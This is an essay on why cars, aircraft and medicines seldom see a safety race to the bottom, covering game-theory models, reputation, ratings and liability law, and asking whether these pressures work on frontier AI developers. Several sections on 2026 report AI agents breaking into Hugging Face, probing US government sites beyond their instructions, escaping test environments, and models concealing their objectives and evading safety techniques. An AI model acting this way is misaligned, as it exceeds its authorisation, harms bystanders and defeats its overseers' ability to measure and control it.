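# How established industries raise product safety standards, and whether the same mechanisms work for AI developers

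## Why firms in established industries do not race to the bottom on safety

Making a product safer for its users and bystanders takes time and money, so competition gives firms a reason to skimp on safety. If rivals respond by skimping too, the result is a race to the bottom, in which all of them end up with less safety than they would prefer. Most long-established industries do not work like this. Cars, aircraft and medicines have a safety floor, the lowest level of safety at which a firm can sell its product without losing more than it gains. The usual explanation is that customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages, governments regulate, and industries set rules for themselves. It is much less clear whether the same forces can maintain a safety floor for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

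Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at the AI developer OpenAI, had argued that competition could push AI companies to spend too little on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they considered why drug companies, which also compete to be first, do not seem to race to the bottom.

Drug companies do gain from speed. A patent runs out on a fixed date, so each extra day of testing shortens the period of protected sales. *ADDME*, a review of drug discovery for the central nervous system, cites an older estimate from the Tufts Center for Drug Discovery that each day of delay costs $1.1 million in revenue for a drug that sells $350 million a year. Testing also costs money. A conference report, *Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry conference 2022*, cites Graham Wylie of the Medical Research Network, who put the cost of developing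 an average drug at about $112,000 a day.

Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that older industries have internalised more of the cost of safety failures, meaning that firms bear costs that would otherwise fall on others. In their account, regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces jointly bring this about, and so raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. They do not test this explanation, and a footnote allows for two others. The best strategy in a technological race may not be to build a big lead, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety a bad idea in AI as much as in other industries.

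If drug companies behave well because regulators and courts make them, there is reason to worry about AI companies that face weaker regulators and courts. If they behave well because a rushed lead is not worth having, AI companies may do the same without outside pressure. The whole argument also assumes that arriving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and the paper acknowledges that latecomers to a market often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language summary of the paper, puts more emphasis on regulation. It says that companies rush to market mainly where outside regulation is weak or missing, and that airlines benefit from strict oversight because passengers know that governments investigate every incident.

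### Who bears the cost of an unsafe product

Suppose a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of accident losses. Buyers who know this will pay $25 more for a saw that has one, so the manufacturer will fit it even if no law requires it. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses this example to show how far a market can improve safety on its own when buyers are perfectly informed. Real buyers are not perfectly informed, and if they believe the guard will save them only $10, they will choose the cheaper saw and the careful manufacturer will lose sales.

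Buyers are most likely to miss a harm that is small, rare, hard to trace to the product, slow to appear or deliberately concealed. They tend to know more about products that sell in large numbers, because the press and regulators watch those products. A fault in a popular drug becomes national news, while one in a local firm's space heaters may get a brief mention at most.

Better information would still leave out people who never bought the product. A cost that falls on people other than the firm and its customers is an externality. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen harmed by an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Neither group can punish the company by shopping elsewhere. Many products can harm both customers and other people. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered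 pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A buyer will pay for brakes that protect their family but has less reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for making firms liable to strangers is stronger than for making them liable to their own customers. They doubt that liability to customers adds much to safety where customers and regulators already put strong pressure on firms, and they report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable safety gain from it. This suggests that the mechanisms may overlap so much that adding one to the others changes little.

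Askell and colleagues expect all of these pressures to be weaker for AI companies than for older industries. Consumers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and even specialists find it hard to explain a neural network's decisions. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor substitute if a failure could be catastrophic or irreversible. Developers may not know how risky their own systems are. An overconfident company will then underspend on safety without meaning to, and a regulator that also doesn't know the risk may set rules that are far too strict or far too lax.

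Much of the harm would also fall on third parties. A biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, not the authority that bought it. Some damage, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, is so diffuse that a court would struggle to hold one company responsible, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or its insurer could pay. Regulation is the obvious remedy, but regulators may lack the technical knowledge it requires, and AI companies can move abroad. The three also noted that few AI-specific rules existed, which is the part of their argument that has dated most since 2019.

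Their last reason is the pace of progress. If one company's system leapt years ahead of everyone else's, the advantage might be so large that the prospect of lost sales or lawsuits would do little to deter the company. Both penalties arrive after the harm, and they work only if the company still depends on its customers and the courts can still enforce a judgment against it.

### A race between two firms

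A small example with made-up numbers shows how the size of the penalty changes a firm's choice. Two firms race to develop the same kind of product, and the first to finish wins a prize worth 100. Each chooses to be fast or careful. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The winner's product fails with probability 0.2 if the firm was fast and 0.02 if it was careful. Failure costs the winner L, which covers lost sales, damages, fines and any other losses to the firm. L includes harm to others only if something makes the firm pay for it. The loser earns and owes nothing.

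A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize less the expected cost of failure.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | L = 100 | L = 250 | L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.5 × (100 − 0.02L) = 50 − 0.01L | 49 | 47.5 | 46 |
| Fast | Careful | 0.8 × (100 − 0.2L) = 80 − 0.16L | 64 | 40 | 16 |
| Careful | Fast | 0.2 × (100 − 0.02L) = 20 − 0.004L | 19.6 | 19 | 18.4 |
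| Fast | Fast | 0.5 × (100 − 0.2L) = 50 − 0.1L | 40 | 25 | 10 |

Against a careful rival, speed pays better than care when 80 − 0.16L > 50 − 0.01L, or 30 > 0.15L, so L must be below 200. Against a fast rival, speed pays better when 50 − 0.1L > 20 − 0.004L, or 30 > 0.096L, so L must be below 312.5. Speed adds 30 percentage points to the chance of winning in both cases, but it adds less to the expected bill when the rival is fast, because the firm wins less often and so pays for failures less often.

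When L is below 200, speed is the better choice whatever the rival does. The result is a race to the bottom, in which both firms choose speed and do worse than if both had chosen care. At L = 100, each expects 40 instead of 49. When L is above 312.5, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Between the two values, each firm does best by matching its rival, so two careful firms will stay careful and two fast firms will stay fast.

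In that middle range, the outcome depends on trust. At L = 250, a firm should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 44%. At L = 210 the threshold is 87%, and at L = 300 it is only about 7%. Askell and colleagues make the same point with a general table of payoffs. Cooperation gets easier when firms trust each other more, gain more from mutual care, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by cheating a careful rival, and lose more from mutual carelessness. "Cooperation" here means keeping up an acceptable standard of safety, and firms that do this can still compete on everything else. Real firms also meet repeatedly, which helps because each can respond later if a rival cuts corners.

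L depends on internalisation, the share of a failure's harm that the firm itself bears. If a failure does 1,000 of harm in all and the firm bears a tenth of it, L is 100 and the firms race. If the firm bears a quarter, trust matters, and at 40% the firms are careful regardless. Lost sales of 90, damages of 80 and fines of 60 together make L 230, but without any one of them L falls below 200 and the firms race again. Damages count towards L only if the firm can pay them. A safety floor can therefore depend on every mechanism even though none would be enough alone. A regulator can also remove the reward for speed without changing L, by refusing to let anyone sell the fast firm's product.

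The prize matters as much as the penalty. Halving the prize to 50 also halves both thresholds, to 100 and 156.25. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two influences in a model of three AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each also wants to win the market. With both influences present, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, against 6% under a common speed limit chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff. The contest for the market accounts for about 91% of that gap if it is removed first, but only about 39% if the uncounted danger is removed first. These figures come from a scenario in which Gan sets the strength of the contest to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so they do not measure any actual company. They do show why a safety rule can achieve less than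 expected if it leaves the reward for speed intact. When every company in the model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies race faster and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

Other recent models are more realistic than the two-firm example and produce the same three-way division. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster ends the profits of both. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can last in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a longer lead before its rival notices.

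*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a decision to stop is final. When risk is high relative to profit, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too. If news of a rival's stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Faster news does not always help, since it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. The paper opens with remarks from January 2026 that fit the case where each firm wants to stop only if the other does. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such remarks are easy to make and do not prove what either company would do.

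A little experimental evidence suggests that people in a race match their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often people played unsafe, but they were more likely to do so when their opponent had just made an unsafe move. The study found this pattern only after its planned hypotheses had failed, and its players were individuals in a game, so it is only a hint about how firms behave. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a bigger penalty will always deter unsafe choices.

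### How to read the evidence

We need data to know whether any of this happens in real industries. Hylton (2013) argues that economic theory can predict what incentives product liability law creates, but only empirical work can establish the law's overall effect on welfare. That work is difficult, mainly because several mechanisms act at once. A car maker whose cars have a dangerous fault may face angry customers, lawsuits and a regulator in the same month, so it is hard to tell which of them led to a later improvement. A flat trend can also hide two opposite changes. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of medicines approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, found no change over time in the share later withdrawn for safety reasons. Yet reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. Monitoring may have improved while the review before approval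 became laxer, but we cannot tell from the withdrawal figures whether this happened.

Selection can also bias comparisons. Firms that are already safe are more willing to join a safety programme, so members can have fewer accidents than non-members even if the programme does nothing. The bias can run the other way when regulators or doctors steer riskier cases into a scheme. In a raw comparison of American medicines for rare diseases, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that serious safety problems were more common among those that had gone through a faster "priority" review. After adjusting for other features of the drugs, it reported long-term use and a prominent warning on the label as independent predictors, but not priority review.

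The best way around these problems is a natural experiment, in which a rule applies to some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to their safety, such as a state border or a size limit. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the group under the rule with the change in a similar group outside it. For example, a government might start inspecting large plants but not small ones. If accidents per thousand workers then fall from 10 to 6 at the large plants and from 9 to 7 at the small ones, the estimated effect is a reduction of 2, because the large plants improved by 4 but the small ones improved by 2 without inspections. This assumes that accident rates at both groups would have changed by the same amount without the inspections, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years. The estimate will be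 wrong if a big lawsuit hit only the large plants at the same time, and too low if the small plants improved because they expected to be inspected next.

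## Customers, reputation and investors

A dangerous product can cost a firm money even if no court or regulator gets involved. Once customers learn of the hazard, some stop buying or insist on a lower price, and investors then value the firm less. A firm that foresees this will spend on safety beforehand. This incentive fails if buyers never find out, blame the wrong firm, have nothing safer to switch to, or don't mind because the harm falls on someone else.

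### Sales after a safety scare

Sales can fall sharply when buyers think a product is unsafe. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and its market share fell from 35% to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell list this among several similar cases. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales in 1996, when *E. coli* bacteria in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales fell by 69%, from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988, because people feared that the cars could suddenly accelerate. Mattel had a smaller drop of 19% after it recalled toys tainted with lead, and sales of Guidant's heart defibrillators also fell by 19% after recalls.

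Polinsky and Shavell chose these cases to show that sales can fall, so we can't infer from them what happens after a typical safety problem. The drop in sales also doesn't always reflect how much the company was at fault. Someone had tampered with the Tylenol capsules after they left the factory, and an American government study later blamed drivers for the Audi accidents. Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, responded by switching to tamper-resistant packaging and giving out coupons for free Tylenol. By the end of the year, Tylenol's market share was back up to 24%.

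Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, a study of car recalls in the United States, that makers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled their cars. Buyers seem to have expected more of them.

Safety can also raise sales. Volvo has been able to charge some of the highest premiums in the car market, apparently because its cars did well in crash tests and had safety features that other makers lacked. Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft partly by fitting a parachute that lowers the whole plane to the ground. Both companies' products protect the people who buy them. Buyers pay the premium because they believe the product is safer, and that belief may be wrong. In one survey, 43% of people thought bottled water was safer than tap water and 3% thought tap water was safer, but Polinsky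 and Shavell acknowledge that the 43% may have exaggerated the difference.

### Why some harms cost a firm so little

Suppose a fault would cost a firm $100 million in lost profit if buyers traced it to the firm, and a $5 million fix would cut the chance of the fault from 10% to 2%. If buyers always trace the fault, the fix saves 8% of $100 million, or $8 million, on average, so it is worth making. If buyers trace it only half the time, the fix saves $4 million on average, and the firm loses money by making it. The same is true if half of the lost customers soon come back. The risk of an unfounded scare doesn't change this calculation, because the fix would not prevent one.

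Delay has a similar effect. If the harm appears after ten years and the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year, the $8 million is worth about $3 million today. Managers who expect to leave before then may give it even less weight.

Buyers can't learn about rare harms from their own experience. If a product causes an accident once in 10,000 uses, somebody who uses it 100 times has about a 1% chance of having one. Those who don't have one will conclude that the product is fine. Buyers therefore depend on sources that collect reports from many users, such as newspapers, regulators and consumer magazines. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the ten largest American newspapers published about 2,800 articles on product safety in 2009. But most readers see only a small fraction of the coverage and may misjudge what they do see.

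Better information does much less for bystanders, who have no purchases to withdraw. They depend on customers caring enough to leave on their behalf.

### Share prices and published ratings

Share prices are a useful check on sales figures because they react to news within hours, before much else has changed. In an event study, researchers compare a firm's share return just after some news with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, did this for serious American airline accidents between 1960 and 1985. The airline lost about 1% of its share value on average, far less than the total cost of the accident to society. They found no clear sign that passengers avoided the airline after accidents before 1978, when the government deregulated fares and routes, and only a minor effect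 after later accidents.

Investors punished airlines for crashes, but shareholders bore only a small part of the harm. Insurance probably explains some of the gap, since insurers pay for much of the damage. Passengers may also have assumed that regulators would deal with whatever had gone wrong. Flying became much safer over those years, but a 1% fall in the share price after a crash seems too small to be the main reason.

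Buyers can learn about a hazard from published ratings before it hurts anyone. Los Angeles County started grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene in 1998, and restaurants displayed their grades at the entrance. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California before and after the change. They found that inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue came to depend more on hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

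The evidence that grading reduced illness has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used more complete data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. There is still evidence that restaurants improved on the things inspectors scored, but a firm can raise its score without making its customers any safer.

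### What buyers can learn about an AI model

When Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that AI buyers would know little about the risks, almost nobody published safety ratings for AI models. Buyers now have some, but those that compare individual models are very new. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a rating meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The rating combines four public tests with one the company developed, which checks whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals. A model does well if it refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

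Customers have only a limited interest in these refusals. A business that buys a model to write software gains little when the model refuses to help a stranger with a cyberattack, and it loses time whenever the model refuses a harmless request. The worst known incidents of 2026 were also of a different kind, in which agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, did things nobody had asked them to do. Artificial Analysis mentions recent incidents of this sort and calls its rating a first step.

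A separate tracker does look at agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it found large differences in how the leading models behave when they work autonomously. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. The market mechanism needs such differences, because buyers can't reward safety if every model is equally risky. But both ratings came out in the first days of December 2026, so it is too early to look for an effect on sales.

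Buyers can also learn only so much from any test, since the developers themselves are unsure. The AI developer Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that this might make it less able to measure how well the models follow human intentions. Unlike car makers running crash tests, AI developers have to worry that their product will behave better during a test than in use.

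There is little public evidence on whether business customers ask for safety, though they have good reasons to ask for some of it. A bank that gives an agent access to its files will want to know that the agent won't delete or leak them, and will probably pay for assurance, as Volvo's customers did. The bank has much less reason to pay for protection against a model helping someone build a weapon, or breaking into another company's computers during training. Because "safety" covers both kinds of risk, strong demand for reliable and secure models would not prove that customers want protection against harm to others.

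### The AI Safety Index

Some ratings judge the company instead of the model. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, says that competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to counter this by making companies' practices visible and comparable, so that companies that do badly suffer damage to their reputations. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a voluntary company survey.

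| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | No |
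| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The scores use the American grade scale, on which an A is worth 4.0. "Existential safety" covers the risk that people lose control of far more capable systems, and no company scored above D+ on it. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. The grades don't yet show that the Index has created pressure to improve, although a stricter panel could also explain the lower grades.

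The four companies that ignored the survey have the four lowest scores. They may be the least safe, or the panel may have marked them down because it had less information about them. The scores also combine 37 quite different indicators, ten of which concern information sharing. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions business readers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports an objection from the French developer Mistral that the approach penalises open models, whose safety controls each customer can build to suit its own needs. It also points out that several of the panel's members are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI.

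Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and took the rise in participation as a sign that they care. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because managers may dislike a low grade even if they lose no customers over it. But a company's rank depends only on how it compares with its rivals. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their systems came near certain danger thresholds. They still took the top four places, so a customer who chooses by rank would keep buying from them.

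### What the 2026 incidents cost the developers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and further incidents came to light over the following months. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report, reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October. This is about as much publicity as a safety failure can get, so if customers and investors were going to punish a developer for unsafe conduct, we would expect to see it here.

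Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, put OpenAI's spending on the investigation at $500,000 a day. That would come to about $180 million over a full year, a small sum for a company trying to raise $30 billion. Pausing may have cost more. OpenAI stopped training its latest models in July and again in September, after agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of the company's own safety standards.

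These are real sacrifices of time in a race between developers. OpenAI may have made them because it feared for its reputation, but lawmakers were also pressing the developers to slow down, and some of its managers may simply have thought that carrying on was too dangerous. This evidence doesn't show whether any customers left.

The revenue figures don't show customers leaving OpenAI over safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, slower than before, and judges that the company struggled relative to OpenAI over those months, even though Anthropic had the better safety grade and OpenAI had the most notorious incident. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to the practical quality of Anthropic's models, problems over data retention, and an impressive rival model from OpenAI. This is one commentator's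 analysis of a single quarter, so it can't rule out that OpenAI lost some worried customers, but if it did, it seems to have gained more by offering a better product.

*OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors were worried about the cost of sustaining the AI boom, in a week when US technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in a day. Over the same period, expectations for Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion, a drop of 25% against 11% for OpenAI, so there is no sign that investors penalised OpenAI more because of the break-in. The comparison is crude, because these figures are hopes and asking prices, and because Cross reports that Anthropic's models had also got out of test environments and into other companies'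 systems.

Even the lower figure was 47% above OpenAI's valuation in March, before the incidents, and in November the company reportedly raised $11 billion at that price, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Its valuation might have risen further without the incidents, but nobody can observe that. The postponement of its stock market listing is not good evidence of a penalty either, because in June, the month before the break-in, the company was already considering a delay until 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026).

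This seems at first to conflict with opinion polls. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while only 10% were more excited than concerned. But a worried person can reasonably keep paying for a chatbot, because cancelling one subscription among millions would mean losing the product's benefits without noticeably reducing the risk. OpenAI's subscribers also lost nothing in the break-in, which harmed bystanders, and those who considered leaving would have found that its main rivals had had incidents too.

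### Does safety sell?

There is a reasonable case that market pressure also works on AI developers. AI models are the kind of product for which Polinsky and Shavell expect this pressure to be strong. They sell in enormous numbers, the press watches them closely, and the companies behind them have several product lines and many future sales to protect. Developers also need vast amounts of outside capital, which gives investors unusual influence if they choose to use it. Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, has become one of the most valuable AI developers.

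Anthropic's success also has other explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits its lead in June largely to an early focus on business customers. Those customers may well have liked its reputation for care, but they could also have chosen it because its models were good at programming. The top three companies in the AI Safety Index are also rich enough to employ many safety researchers, so commercial success may lead to good safety grades as much as the reverse.

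Sometimes the customer wants fewer restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors of significant harm to its reputation from the dispute, and that other customers might delay buying, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that customers have left. But the government did punish Anthropic for limiting how its product could be used. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed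 their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic uses its prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and makes clear that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. If Anthropic believed that shareholders would pay more for caution, it would have had good reason to advertise its caution.

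## Liability law in established industries

Liability law lets people sue a firm for harm its products cause them. A firm that expects to pay damages has a reason to prevent the harm, even if its customers don't know or care about the danger. Most research on whether this works comes from the United States, where Polinsky and Shavell estimate that people filed about 79,000 product liability cases in 2006.

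### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Until the 1960s, Americans hurt by a product usually had to prove fraud, breach of warranty, or negligence, meaning that the firm had taken less than reasonable care. Courts then began to apply strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective products cause, however careful it was.

Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), point out that "strict" is a misleading name for the newer rule, because the product must still be defective. The law recognises three kinds of defect:

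- A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as a ladder with one bad weld. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care.
- A design defect affects every unit. The maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost.
- A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

To decide whether a design or warning was defective, a court has to ask what would have been reasonable. This is close to asking whether the firm was negligent, so in practice strict liability and negligence differ less than their names suggest.

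In theory, either rule can lead a firm to take the right amount of care. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. Suppose a manufacturer can fit nothing, a shield, or a shield and an automatic cut-off. The table uses made-up numbers to show the manufacturer's costs in millions of dollars a year, assuming that every victim collects full damages and the courts treat a mower without a shield as negligent.

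| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm | Firm's total cost, strict liability | Firm's total cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shield | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Shield and cut-off | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The shield is best for society because it has the lowest total cost of precaution and harm. It is also the cheapest choice for the firm under both rules. The cut-off costs another $4 million and prevents only $2 million of harm, so neither rule gives the firm a financial reason to fit it.

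Negligence depends more than strict liability on what the court knows. If judges have never heard of the shield and demand nothing, the firm fits nothing. If they wrongly demand the cut-off as well, the firm will fit both, because complying would cost $6 million and fitting only the shield and paying damages would cost $7 million. Strict liability avoids both mistakes, since the firm pays for the harm and can judge for itself which precautions are worthwhile. But customers who expect full compensation may become careless. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (Viscusi, 2012) notes that economists therefore usually combine strict liability with a rule that holds careless victims responsible too.

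Both rules get weaker when victims don't sue or can't prove their case. Under strict liability, this manufacturer fits the shield only if victims collect more than 40% of the harm. If they collect a third, the firm's total cost is $3.3 million without the shield and $3.7 million with it. Courts could fix this by tripling the damages in the cases that succeed. This is the main economic argument for punitive damages, which are awards beyond the victim's loss. Viscusi says actual punitive awards bear little relation to this principle. By 2008, American courts had made 100 punitive awards of at least $100 million each, including one of $145 billion. Firms can't easily plan safety spending around sums this hard to predict.

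### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that could not pay the full damages a court might award is called judgment-proof, and it will skip precautions that are well worth taking.

Suppose a precaution costs $4 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million a year, so society gains far more than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, a firm with $10 billion in assets would take the precaution, because it would have to pay for all the harm. A firm with $500 million in assets can lose no more than that, however bad the disaster is. The precaution saves this firm an expected 0.5% of $500 million, or $2.5 million a year, which is less than the $4 million cost, so it would not take the precaution.

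The precaution is worth its $4 million cost to the firm only if the firm has at least $800 million in assets, because 0.5% of $800 million is $4 million. A firm with exactly $800 million would still refuse an equally effective precaution that cost $5 million, although society would gain from one that cost up to $50 million. Punitive damages don't help, because a court that triples the award still can't collect more than the firm has.

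A negligence rule can do somewhat better. Suppose a firm that takes the precaution is free from all liability, and a firm that skips it must pay for any disaster. Taking the precaution then saves the $500 million firm an expected 1% of its assets, or $5 million, so it will spend the $4 million the precaution costs. The asset threshold for taking the precaution falls to $400 million, though very small firms will still skip it under either rule. But negligence works this way only if the court knows which precaution the firm should have taken, which is least likely for a new technology.

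### More lawsuits, but no visible gain in safety

Liability grew greatly in the United States during the 1970s and 1980s. If it has a large effect on safety, accidents should have fallen faster as a result. The law professor George Priest looked for such a change in national accident statistics and found none. His figures covered broad categories that included many accidents unrelated to faulty products, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

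Polinsky and Shavell therefore rely more on evidence from three industries. The first is small aircraft, whose makers spent $24 million on defending and paying liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates fell more slowly in the two decades after strict liability arrived than in the two decades before. This makes a large safety benefit from liability less likely, though it doesn't prove that liability failed, because the easiest improvements may have come first.

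John Graham used regression analysis, which tries to separate the effects of several influences, to study deaths among car occupants from 1950 to 1988, and found no detectable benefit from liability. He also did five case studies: the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, Ford transmissions, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. He thought liability had not been necessary for the safety improvement in any of these cases, because other pressures would eventually have produced it. For example, Ford modified the fuel tanks of older Pintos that new federal rules did not cover, even though this might have looked like an admission of guilt in court.

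Graham thought liability had contributed to some of the improvements or brought them forward. The timing matters because a dangerous car can kill many people in the years before its maker would have fixed it anyway.

The third product is the DPT vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus. Richard Manning found that its makers faced an average of two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same, so the threat of lawsuits can't have made its design safer, although it might have affected how carefully firms produced it.

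### The dispute over these studies

Polinsky and Shavell have doubts about liability to customers, partly because of these studies and partly because of its legal costs. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on average on legal expenses, so a small gain in safety may not be worth the money.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that aircraft and vaccines are unusual products. Aircraft buyers have an obvious interest in avoiding crashes, and biology and regulation limit how a firm can redesign a vaccine, so the results may not apply to toasters or power tools. They also think lawsuits support the other mechanisms. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that journalists then report and regulators investigate, so customers and regulators might put less pressure on firms if nobody could sue.

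Their most important objection is that the studies compare extensive liability with somewhat less liability. Manufacturers were already liable for negligence before the 1960s, and none of the studies estimates how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Most of the safety benefit may come from having some liability rather than none.

Polinsky and Shavell, in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), find this implausible. They argue that if negligence had made firms take precautions, a stricter rule should have made them take more, and accident rates should have fallen. For example, if a court doesn't know that how fast a firm cools its glass bottles affects whether they later crack, only strict liability gives the firm a reason to cool them properly.

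This reply is partly convincing. Negligence law may already have led firms to take the cheap and effective precautions, leaving only small improvements for the stricter rule to bring about. Courts also judge design defects in much the same way as negligence, so the change in the law may have been modest. But aircraft makers' liability costs rose almost ninefold, which should have had some effect if firms could still make large improvements cheaply. The studies are reasonable evidence against adding more liability where there is already plenty, but they provide little evidence about an industry that starts with almost none.

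Interviews give a more favourable picture of liability. In 1983 George Eads and Peter Reuter reported that executives of large firms thought liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often left them unsure what to change. Polinsky and Shavell exclude such surveys because the surveys don't measure accidents. They also note that two national business surveys, from 1986 and 1987, reached markedly different results.

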